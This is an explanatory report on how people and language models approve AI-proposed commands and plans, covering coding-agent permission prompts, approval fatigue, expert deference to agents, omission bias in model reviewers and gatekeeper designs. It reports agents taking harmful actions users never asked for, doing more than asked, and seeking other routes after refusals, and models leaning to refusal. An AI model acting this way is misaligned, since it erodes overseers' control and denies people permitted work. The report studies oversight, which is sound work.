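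New laws could add to the pressure on doctors to agree with an AI. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' group, called for state and federal laws to protect doctors when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. The association also wants hospitals and insurers to be responsible for harmful errors by AI products that they require doctors to use. A doctor who followed the AI's advice would clearly qualify for the first protection. Unless lawmakers also counted a careful decision to override the AI as using it as intended, the law would reduce the blame for harm from following the AI but not for harm from overriding it.

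## Developers approving a coding agent's plans and commands

The studies of doctors and jurors mostly used invented cases. The largest body of data on how people answer an AI's proposals in their ordinary work comes from software developers who use coding agents. These are programs built on language models that edit files, run commands and test the results until they finish a task. Many of them stop to ask for permission, and the companies that sell them can count how often users approve or refuse.

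### Two kinds of approval

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally showed developers a permission prompt by default before every file change and every shell command, such as one to delete a folder. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, developers therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away.

In plan approval, the agent describes how it would do the whole task, and the developer accepts or rejects the plan before the agent changes anything. Some tools also let the developer edit the proposed action or attach comments to an approval (*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, 2026).

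If a developer ignores a permission prompt, the agent waits and the command never runs. Only approving requires an action, so omission bias should produce many refusals.

### How often developers say yes

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of permission prompts, while the same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans. The approval rate for prompts was up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, although the number of users had been growing fast and newcomers may account for some of the change.

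A 97% approval rate doesn't show whether people would refuse a command they ought to refuse, because most of the commands were probably routine. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them work in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no damage. Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

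About 17% of testers refused the dangerous command when it came early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue. Some of the drop may also be because the late group contained more testers who click without reading, since they get through more prompts.

Wrecking a test environment would have had no consequences for the testers, so some may have noticed the danger and clicked yes anyway. But people who know they are being evaluated normally take more care than usual, so it isn't clear which way the setting biased the result. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published these figures to explain why an automated check would replace most permission prompts by default, and poor human performance strengthened its case.

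There is some evidence from real projects, though it comes from the same company. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, about as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The rate in ordinary sessions must be far lower, because these sessions had been flagged, but in that 6.3% manual approval did not prevent the harm.

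Many users also say yes in advance. At some point, 62% had either turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The 97% excludes actions that ran without a prompt.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains, so even a developer who reads every prompt carefully may not know how much harm she is allowing.

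### Why yes is the easy answer

Unlike a drug regulator who refuses an application, a developer who refuses a command interrupts her own work. She gave the agent its task, and the task isn't getting done while the agent waits for her. She may also have to answer another prompt, because agents look for another way to do the job after a refusal, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out. These burdens raise e, the trouble of rejecting, in the approval rule.

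The other terms are small. Harm is hard to trace to a particular click, which keeps q low. Only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited what their agents did. The penalty for being found at fault, b, is low when the damage is easy to repair, as it usually is. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents of many kinds, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though this relies on a model's classification.

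Suppose refusing takes a developer one minute, and a harmful command has a 1% chance of leading to 20 minutes of awkward explanations. We can leave out rc, since a mistaken refusal does her little harm beyond that lost minute. If λ and k are both 1, the personal term is 0.01 × 20 − 1, or −0.8 minutes. She will therefore approve a command expected to waste up to 0.8 minutes more than it saves. Over a hundred prompts this could add up to 80 minutes, though the loss from any one approval would be too small for her to notice.

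This explains why somebody would approve slightly bad commands, but not why 86% of the testers approved a clearly dangerous one. Saving 0.8 minutes is trivial compared with deleting a project. The rule assumes that the approver has estimated the harm, and most of the testers probably hadn't read the prompt closely enough to do that.

Approving prompts without reading them can even make sense for the developer. Suppose it takes 20 seconds to read a prompt properly, and one command in 1,000 would destroy five hours of her work. Reading every prompt would then save her an average of 18 seconds of work per prompt (18,000 ÷ 1,000), less than the 20 seconds it takes. If the same command would also destroy five hours of a colleague's work, reading would save the two of them an average of 36 seconds per prompt, but still only 18 of hers. If she considers only her own time, she will skip the reading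 even though it would save the two of them time overall.

Developers seem to take more care when others depend on them. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. One who built many prototypes was happy to let the agent "run wild" when the design didn't matter. Another, who worked on part of a larger system, said "I read every single line. I approve every single line." He expected to meet with colleagues who relied on him to know exactly how the code worked.

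Habit, like convenience, favors approval. Where people approve 97% of prompts, refusing is unusual, so they would probably expect to regret a refusal more than an approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against taking repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust in the agent, since they may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

### What a rejected plan means

People who click through commands can evidently still say no, since they rejected 39% of plans. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes in ordinary language what the agent will do. It also covers hours of work, so a few minutes of reading are more likely to be worthwhile. Refusing a plan wastes little work because the agent hasn't written any code yet. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed preferred to settle the design first because changing the code later was worse.

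The interviewees drafted plans together with the agent, and rejecting a draft was often a request for changes. They asked why it wanted two classes (units of code) where one might do, or wrote the crucial few lines themselves and gave them to it. If developers rejected 39% of all drafts, and the agent kept revising until they accepted one, every task would still go ahead after an average of about 1.6 drafts (1 ÷ 0.61). A 39% rejection rate therefore wouldn't have to mean that people turn down two in five of an AI's proposals. Anthropic didn't report how many of the rejected plans the agent revised and resubmitted.

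Nobody also measured whether the rejected plans were good. Some would have broken the software, and developers were right to refuse those. Others would have worked but were not what the developer wanted. One interviewee remarked that a problem can be solved in thousands of ways. A developer is entitled to reject one of them because she prefers another, since the project is hers. A rejection is a mistake if it leaves her worse off by her own standards, and counting clicks can't identify those cases.

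She also bears most of the consequences, unlike a regulator or the depot manager. If she refuses a good plan, the bug is still there in the afternoon, so the mistake is hard to miss. The 39% is therefore weak evidence of how often someone would refuse good plans whose benefits go to other people.

Approving a plan also gives developers less control than it seems to. Several interviewees treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and judged the finished work partly by the quality of the plan. Most of them rarely watched the agent while it worked. But participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than asked without exceeding their permissions. The developers' tasks were small and the interviews were in the summer of 2025, so relying on the plan and rarely watching the agent may be riskier now that agents work for much longer at a time.

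### Whose judgement is it?

Rejecting a plan shows that a developer disagreed with it, but she may accept a plan she wouldn't have chosen herself. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this assumption in a randomised trial.

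*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended expanding or ending it. Along the way, they had to make four choices between two defensible methods, such as measuring the harvest per hectare or per dollar spent. For each choice and for the final recommendation, a coin flip secretly decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

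The analysts chose the agent's preferred method 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if its preference had made no difference. The agent's view also led many of them to change a position they had already taken. Its preference on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But its preferences on the four methods were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. An approver who thinks hard about the final yes or no may therefore be choosing between options that the agent's earlier choices have already shaped.

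When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. So approvers' own reports are a poor guide to whether they made up their own minds.

Both options were defensible, so the analysts weren't wrong to follow the agent, and the trial doesn't show that they would have accepted a bad argument. The trial was also small, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Still, fear of a lawsuit might make a doctor defer to an agent, and the analysts deferred without that fear. They had no stake in the fictional cooperative and no strong views about how to measure its harvest, which may be why they deferred more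 than the developers who rejected plans.

The trial measured deference to the agent rather than readiness to approve. An agent that favoured caution might well have made the analysts more cautious.

### Whether approving wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem is the design of the agents, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user has to supervise the agent while doing her own work, and she gets so many prompts that she learns to stop reading them. She also writes less code herself, so she gradually loses the skill and familiarity with the project that she needs to spot mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in 1983 and called it an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

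They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company treats approvals as a sign of success when it trains its next agent, a tired user's quick yes counts in favour of whatever she approved. Training could then produce agents that write confident, easily skimmed plans, which users would check even less.

The tester study fits the first part of the argument, but one session is too short for anyone to lose a skill. The evidence for lost skills comes mostly from other kinds of work, and the feedback loop is a warning about what could happen. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise and that often come faster than they can follow.

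Usage data gives the objectors some support. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped checking every step and instead intervened when something went wrong, which could be a better use of their attention. However, only about a third of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, so the rise in interruptions is weak evidence that users were catching dangerous actions.

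No approver could check everything anyway. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. One answer is to ask for fewer, larger approvals, and the contrast between commands and plans suggests that people would take these more seriously. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes letting low-risk actions proceed without approval, asking about risky ones and forbidding some.

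Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from it. A separate approver isn't tempted to approve work without checking it and may read more carefully, but, like the regulator, she has little to lose by refusing a good plan. In the earlier example, e falls from 1 to 0 and the personal term rises from −0.8 to +0.2 minutes, so she turns down some commands that would have done slightly more good than harm.

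Another of their suggestions, planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the approver catches them, could guard against this. An organisation could also plant sound proposals that look alarming and count how many the approver refuses.

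## Language models asked to choose between acting and not acting

Approvers can now ask a language model to assess a plan before they decide. The analysts in the farming cooperative trial mostly adopted their agent's preferences, so if models lean towards inaction, the people they advise may refuse more plans without knowing why. In some systems, one model judges another's plans with no human approver at this stage. In *RIME* (2026), a project on automated music editing, a model rejected 7,908 of 23,243 plans (34%).

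A high rejection rate alone doesn't show bias, because the plans may be bad. In tests of an agent design called *VReAct* (2026), the model judging the plans rejected all five, and the agent answered each question without a plan. The judge was probably right, since across all the test runs the agent succeeded in 1 of 12 when it carried out a plan and in 12 of 15 when it didn't. To tell a biased judge from a strict one, researchers have to control the consequences of approving and of rejecting, and so far they have mostly done this with moral dilemmas.

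### More reluctant than people

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Its first study compared the models with 285 people from a representative US sample. It used 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and 9 problems that set a person's own interest against everyone's, such as whether to save water in a drought.

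In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more strongly than people. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that this was true whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule, so strict rule-following doesn't explain it. In an example close to an approver's decision, the models were asked whether to legalise a controversial practice that would benefit public health, and they tended to recommend leaving things as they were.

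The models were more altruistic than people in the other nine problems, but mainly when altruism required no action. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a job that they hated but that helped many people.

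The second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways. The models again favoured inaction and, unlike people, most of them also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, listed GPT-4o as an exception.

A bias towards inaction and a bias towards answering "no" can favour opposite choices, depending on how a question is worded. Suppose you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. If the question is "Do you leave the call to help?", answering "no" means doing nothing. If it is "Do you stay on the call?", answering "no" means getting up. When a plan lapses unless somebody approves it, both biases favour refusal if the question is "Should we approve this?" If the question is "Should we turn this down?", the bias towards inaction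 still favours refusal, but the bias towards "no" favours approval.

For the third study, with 491 people, Cheung and colleagues adapted everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Both biases appeared in the models again. People's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the "yes" and "no" wordings, while the four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

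The last study looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. One had only learned to predict text, one had been fine-tuned (trained further) to work as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, had been fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong biases. The study covered one family of models, but its results suggest that the biases come less from imitating human writing than from what developers do afterwards. Maier told Dolan that developers commonly rely on people's ratings of a model's answers, which can't detect such inconsistencies. That seems right, because someone rating one cautious "no" doesn't see that the model also said "no" to the opposite question.

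*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements did not hold up. Cheung and colleagues used several wordings, which protects their results to some extent. There is also a contrary finding in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), where GPT-4 rated harmful acts and harmful omissions as equally permissible, though only in ten stories where the harm was mild.

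### The injured deer

Suppose you have hit a deer with your car, and it is lying in the road, badly injured. A friend travelling with you knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend waits for your instruction, and you decide whether to have the deer killed. In the other, the friend is about to kill the deer, and you decide whether to intervene.

If you answer "no" to the first question, the deer goes on suffering, and if you answer "no" to the second, it dies quickly. Someone who thinks killing the deer is right should say "yes" and then "no", and someone who thinks it is wrong should say "no" and then "yes". Answering "no" to both counts as omission bias, because what happens to the deer then depends on the default. Answering "yes" to both counts as action bias. The test can detect either bias without assuming a correct answer about the deer.

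Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a benchmark called OMIT from 657 such pairs and gave models the two halves of each pair separately. To find the pairs most likely to divide opinion, they had a model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher, including a utilitarian and a Kantian, and kept the 218 pairs on which at least two of the five consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The table gives the results for 13 models on these 218 pairs.

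| Model | "No" to both (omission bias) | "Yes" to both (action bias) | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 72% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22% | 2% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 0% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
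| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |

The numbers after some of the names give the model's size in billions of parameters. In each of the three families with two sizes, the larger model showed less omission bias. The rate fell from 55% to 30% for Gemma, from 49% to 11% for Llama and from 27% to 17% for Qwen. Lee and colleagues don't treat this as a general rule, because the models may also differ in their training.

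A low rate in the first column doesn't make a model reliable. Gemini 2.0 Flash almost never let the default decide, but it intervened in both versions of nearly a quarter of the pairs, which is just as inconsistent. GPT-4o's inconsistent answers, 13 pairs of "no" and 19 of "yes", show no clear lean, although it was one of the four models that Cheung and colleagues tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more consistent than most, but 39 of its 40 inconsistent pairs were "no".

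The selected pairs were unusually hard. The first eight models Lee and colleagues tested averaged an omission bias of 30% on them, but 17% on a random sample of all 657. Lee and colleagues didn't give the pairs to people, so the table can't show whether the models were worse than a human approver.

These rates also do not determine λ. When two outcomes are almost equally good, either a λ of 1.1 or a λ of 10 is enough to make someone choose inaction both times. A model with a 30% rate would not necessarily refuse 30% of good plans, because many good plans have benefits that far outweigh their harms.

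### Prompts that help and prompts that backfire

Lee and colleagues tried four ways of prompting the first eight models to answer better. These are the average results.

| Prompt | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step first | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a general moral principle, then apply it | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Give a tentative answer, argue against it, then decide | 40% | 5% | 54% |
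| Give a tentative answer, imagine the default reversed, then decide | 57% | 1% | 42% |

Thinking step by step roughly halved the models' omission bias, but only half of that improvement came from more consistent answers. The other half came from action bias, where models intervened in both versions of a question. Llama-3.1-70B became less consistent (84% to 75%) because its action bias rose from 5% to 17%. An approver who changed in the same way would wrongly reject fewer requests but wrongly approve more.

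One of the pairs shows how prompting a model to reason first can help. A doctor has a colleague who is illegally giving free medicine to poor patients. In one version the doctor must decide whether to report the colleague, and in the other whether to withdraw a report that will otherwise go in. When Llama-3.1-70B answered directly, it said "no" to both. When it reasoned first, it weighed the patients' need for the medicine against the law and concluded in both versions that the supply should continue, so it declined to make the report in the first and withdrew it in the second.

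The average for the moral principle prompt is misleading because the prompt raised omission bias from 49% to 90% in one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. In the other seven models, it cut average omission bias from 27% to 11% and raised consistency from 66% to 76%, slightly more than thinking step by step did.

Asking a model to imagine the default reversed nearly doubled the bias, though it seemed an obvious remedy because the test itself reverses the default. This prompt and the other one that backfired both ask for a tentative answer first. Lee and colleagues think that an uncertain model tends to start with "no" and then finds reasons for it, which resembles how people defend decisions they have already made.

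General warnings about bias may not help either. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts meant to counter errors of judgement, including status quo bias, lowered the accuracy of three models by 4.4%. Directly altering the models' internal activity worked better, cutting biased answers by 26–32%, but in one model it lowered scores on other benchmarks by up to 19 percentage points.

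### Newer models and the word "no"

In OMIT, doing nothing always means answering "no". A model that tends to answer "no" regardless of the question would therefore seem to have omission bias even if it had no preference for inaction, and Cheung and colleagues had found this tendency in most of their models.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) measured this bias in ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Huang used 20 dilemmas, 19 of them taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues' set, and asked each model both whether it approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it. A score of −1 means always answering "no" to both questions, 1 means always answering "yes" to both, and 0 means that the two answers are consistent.

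Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when it answered without reasoning first. Most of this (−0.70) came from the word itself, and the rest from its being the second option. Some of the 39 double refusals in the OMIT results may therefore have had little to do with inaction. Reasoning before answering moved the score 0.70 closer to zero.

The pull towards "no" was weak or absent in several of the newest models. Claude Sonnet 5 leaned slightly towards "yes" (0.07 and 0.12), and Claude Opus 5 had only small biases of any kind when it reasoned as much as possible. GPT-5.6 Luna scored close to zero (−0.08), but in a further test that replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as "A" and "B", it tended to agree with whatever the question proposed (0.42 on a similar scale). When Huang asked about the opposite course of action instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose", this tendency shrank to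 between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero.

The models answered consistently when they clearly favoured one side, and wording affected their answers most when they were nearly undecided. If the same is true of plans, the wording of the question will affect a model's advice more on a narrow improvement like the new forklift route than on a plan that prevents hundreds of days of injury.

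Organisations can avoid much of the problem by not asking for a yes or no. Huang also had the models write in their own words what they would do, and used other models to classify the answers. The answers committed to one side 97.5% of the time, and two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of them. The answers also matched the models' ratings of each course of action fairly well (a median correlation of 0.87).

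Huang's study measured models' preference for particular words and positions, and did not test for omission bias. The most recent models tested for omission bias include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, which are well behind the leading models of late 2026. The leading models may show less of the bias, since larger models did better within each family that Lee and colleagues tested. But training for chat seemed to introduce the bias, and developers change how they train each generation.

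### From dilemmas to plans

A dilemma is a poor substitute for a plan approval. It states the consequences as facts, whereas a model reviewing a real plan has to estimate them and may doubt them. The reviewing model can also suggest changes or ask for more evidence, as a human approver can. And a model may not act the way it answers a dilemma. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes models that call an action wrong when they observe a situation but take the same action when placed inside it.

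A model has no career to protect either, so the personal term in the approval rule should not affect it. But training could produce a similar effect if the people who rate a model's answers mark down harmful advice to act more than harmful advice to do nothing. The model would then learn to advise inaction, much as Schmidt thought congressional hearings taught FDA staff to refuse drugs. This explanation is a guess, though it fits the comparison of the three Llama models.

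Developers can also train models to favour acting. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a model judged how well AI agents handled harmless and harmful tasks, and its judgements were used to train the agents. The designers had it penalise agents for refusing harmless tasks and favour completing the task in borderline cases. A model trained this way might approve too many borderline plans, and an organisation using it as a reviewer might not know that.

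The depot could check this with the paired-frame test, giving its planning system the same forklift plan twice, in separate sessions. In one version, the trucks will keep using the old crossing unless the manager approves the new route, and the question is whether she should approve it. In the other, the new route opens on Monday unless she cancels it, and the question is whether she should cancel. If the system answers "no" both times, its advice depends on the default, and she should decide about the route without it.

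## A worked example: approving one of several AI-generated plans

Most of the approvers discussed so far had a single proposal to accept or refuse. AI systems can draft many plans for the same problem, so an approver may have several to choose from.

### Who proposes and who decides

Drexler describes an open agency as an alternative to a single AI agent that makes its own plans and carries them out. Someone states a goal, and several AI models draft different plans for reaching it. Other models compare and criticise the drafts, most of which are discarded. Separate systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline, while independent monitors check the results so that people can revise the plan. The planner must write out the plan for other systems to follow, so people can usually read it too, and Drexler calls poorly explained plans "good candidates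 for rejection".

Drexler's later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, leaves the choice between plans to humans, with AI advisers who point out problems and clarify the trade-offs. People keep control partly because they can reject any proposal. Rejection has no downside for the planning model, but the people the plan would have helped can lose a great deal. Neither essay considers approvers who reject good plans.

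David Dalrymple (davidad) added a stakeholder vote. In his design, AI systems help people build a scientific model of the world and state what they want, then search for a policy that does well in the model and is a compromise between the stakeholders. The stakeholders receive one report on the proposed policy and another on what is expected to happen without it, then vote on whether to go ahead.

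In 2024 he marked this draft as largely outdated and referred readers to a research programme he was directing at ARIA, a British government funding agency. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposes a "gatekeeper" for AI systems. People audit a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and decide how much risk is acceptable. An AI system must then prove that its actions stay within that limit. A simple program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI's own claims, and groups of stakeholders make the final decision. As an example, he caps the probability that the AI injures somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This cap excludes harm that the AI could have prevented.

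In May 2026, the programme's new director, Ammann, reported in the second version of *Safeguarded AI* that countries had become less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time. The programme had cancelled its machine-learning strand and would start with cybersecurity. The new version keeps the comparison with doing nothing, but it also covers both kinds of mistake. Ammann expects that if people can't check what AI produces, they will suffer security incidents and fail to adopt beneficial uses of AI.

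### Three plans for the same hospitals

Imagine an open agency working for a group of ten hospitals, where 30 patients a year die of sepsis, a runaway reaction to infection. The critics pass three plans to the group's medical director:

- Plan A gives strong antibiotics to every patient who might have sepsis. It would prevent 20 deaths a year and cause 12, through allergic reactions and the gut infections that antibiotics can bring on.
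- Plan B gives the antibiotics only after a positive blood test. It would prevent 8 deaths and cause 2.
- Plan C has nurses check high-risk patients more often. It would prevent 3 deaths and cause none.

The director scores each plan by the deaths it prevents minus λ times the deaths it causes. Refusing everything scores 0.

| λ | Plan A (20 − 12λ) | Plan B (8 − 2λ) | Plan C | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
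| 1 | 8 | 6 | 3 | A |
| 2 | −4 | 4 | 3 | B |
| 4 | −28 | 0 | 3 | C |

She switches from A to B when λ passes 1.2, and from B to C when it passes 2.5. The median participant in the flu experiment, with a λ of about 1.1, would choose A, and a typical participant in DeKay's card-ranking study, with a λ of 1.57, would choose B. If the forecasts are right, B would lead to two more deaths a year than A, and C to five more than A.

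An approver's reluctance does less harm when there are several plans. If the agency had offered only plan A, a director with a λ of 2 would have refused it, and her reluctance would have led to eight extra deaths a year instead of two. This is a good reason to ask for many drafts, provided that the critics let through plans of different kinds. A critic that leans towards inaction, as some language models do, might drop plan A before the director sees it, and then even an impartial director couldn't choose it.

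Suppose plan C is not available and an inquiry follows any plan that causes deaths. The director would never say that avoiding the inquiry is worth five lives, but she acts as if it were. With a λ of 2, plan A scores −9 and plan B scores −1, so she rejects both. Six more patients die each year than under plan B, which she thought better for patients than doing nothing. She rejects both plans only because both pressures apply. With a λ of 2 and no inquiry, she would choose B, and with the inquiry and a λ of 1, she would choose A, which would score 3.

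A limit like Dalrymple's would apply to the deaths a plan causes, regardless of how many lives it saves. If the hospitals allowed up to five expected deaths a year, A would fail and the director could choose between B and C. If they allowed only one, C alone would pass. A plan that prevented 200 deaths and caused 12 would fail either limit, although even a director with a λ of 4 would want it. But the hospitals would set the limit before anyone had drafted a plan, so nobody could adjust it to block a particular one.

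### Caution and doubtful forecasts

A reluctant approver may simply not believe the forecasts. Suppose another director gives all deaths equal weight but expects plans to deliver only half the benefits that the planners promise. Her score for a plan is B/2 − H. Since

B − 2H = 2(B/2 − H)

her scores are exactly half those of a director with a λ of 2, and the two directors always rank plans in the same order. (Here they are −2, 2 and 1.5.) The same holds for any other λ if the sceptic divides the benefits by it. Errors about harm count too. If plans prevent 20% fewer deaths than forecast and cause 60% more, a λ of 2 again gives the right ranking, because 1.6 ÷ 0.8 is 2.

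Both directors choose plan B, so we can't distinguish them by their choices alone. But if somebody showed that the planners' past forecasts had been accurate, the sceptic would switch to plan A, while the director with a λ of 2 would stay with plan B.

The sceptic has a good argument, because forecasts for the plans that reach an approver tend to be too optimistic even when every forecaster is honest. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains why. Every forecast contains some error, and the plan that looks best is often one whose error happened to be favourable. In the paper's example, which the online article *Optimizer's curse* repeats, three options are all worth zero. The estimates are right on average, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. If the hospital forecasts had errors with a standard deviation of five lives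 a year, the winner among three equally good plans would look, on average, about four lives a year better than it was.

The overestimate is smaller when some options really are better than others, but not by as much as Smith and Winkler first thought. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) considers three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. Someone who takes the highest estimate picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave 0.22.

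The effect also grows with the number of options. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, it reaches about two standard deviations with 30 options. In the hospital example, that would be ten lives a year, which is more than the net benefit of plan A.

Researchers have measured the same effect in AI systems that search for improvements. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) examined a program that rewrites a language model's instructions and keeps the version that scores best on 100 questions. If none of nine versions were really better than the original, the best of them would still typically appear to gain 2.6 points, and one time in 20 it would appear to gain 4.6 or more. In *WingBench* (2026), AI agents search for better wing designs using a fast but imperfect evaluator. Its errors are largest for designs unlike those it learned from,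 and the search tends to move toward such designs. A design has an advantage if the evaluator misses its flaws.

An open agency's critics can reduce these errors, but critics that learned from similar data may all miss the same flaw. The director should therefore get a fresh forecast of the winning plan from a system that played no part in choosing it. The forecast for doing nothing doesn't need this correction, because nobody picked it out of 30 for looking good. Comparing it with the winning plan's original forecast is therefore biased towards the plan, which justifies some extra caution about approving.

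It is harder to say how much. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The approver starts with m, the average result of similar plans, and moves towards the forecast f according to how reliable it is:

adjusted estimate = m + w(f − m), where w = s²/(s² + σ²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the plans' true results, and σ is the standard deviation of the forecast's errors. Suppose that similar plans have saved two lives a year on average, with s = 3, and that bolder plans are harder to forecast.

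| Plan | Forecast net lives saved (f) | Forecast error (σ) | Weight on the forecast (w) | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 0.20 | 3.2 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 0.69 | 4.8 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 2.9 |

Plan B now comes first, as it does for a director with a λ of 2. But if plan A were the only option, a director using the adjusted estimate would approve it, while one with a λ of 2 would refuse it. The adjustment can make a positive estimate negative only if similar plans usually do harm. For example, if similar plans had caused a net loss of four lives a year on average, plan A's estimate would fall to −1.6.

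Harmful proposals also make the overestimate worse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems in which a language model proposes changes and keeps those that test well. If a change makes the system one point worse and the test has errors of about one point, the change will pass about 16% of the time. When it passes, the test will have overstated its value by about 1.5 points on average. So whether an approver should be as reluctant as a λ of 2 implies depends heavily on how good the typical proposal is, which she can learn only from past results.

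Reluctance can also be right when nobody can undo a plan. Imagine a ten-year plan that is equally likely to save ten lives a year or to cause six extra deaths a year. If the director must commit to all ten years now, approving it saves 20 lives on average. If she waits a year for another hospital group's results and goes ahead only if they are good, she saves 45 on average. But if she could stop the plan after a bad first year, approving it at once would save 47 on average. Waiting is worthwhile only if new evidence is on its way, since otherwise each year of delay means two fewer lives saved on average.

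Distrust of the planner is a better reason for refusing, but it doesn't justify a high λ. Suppose each plan has a 1% chance of hiding something that would kill 1,000 people. The ten expected deaths outweigh the net benefit of any of the three plans, so the director should refuse them all. Raising λ won't make her do that, because λ multiplies only the caused harm in the forecast. Plan C would score 3 at any λ. A planner trying to get a harmful plan approved would forecast no harm, which would make a more honest planner look worse by comparison.

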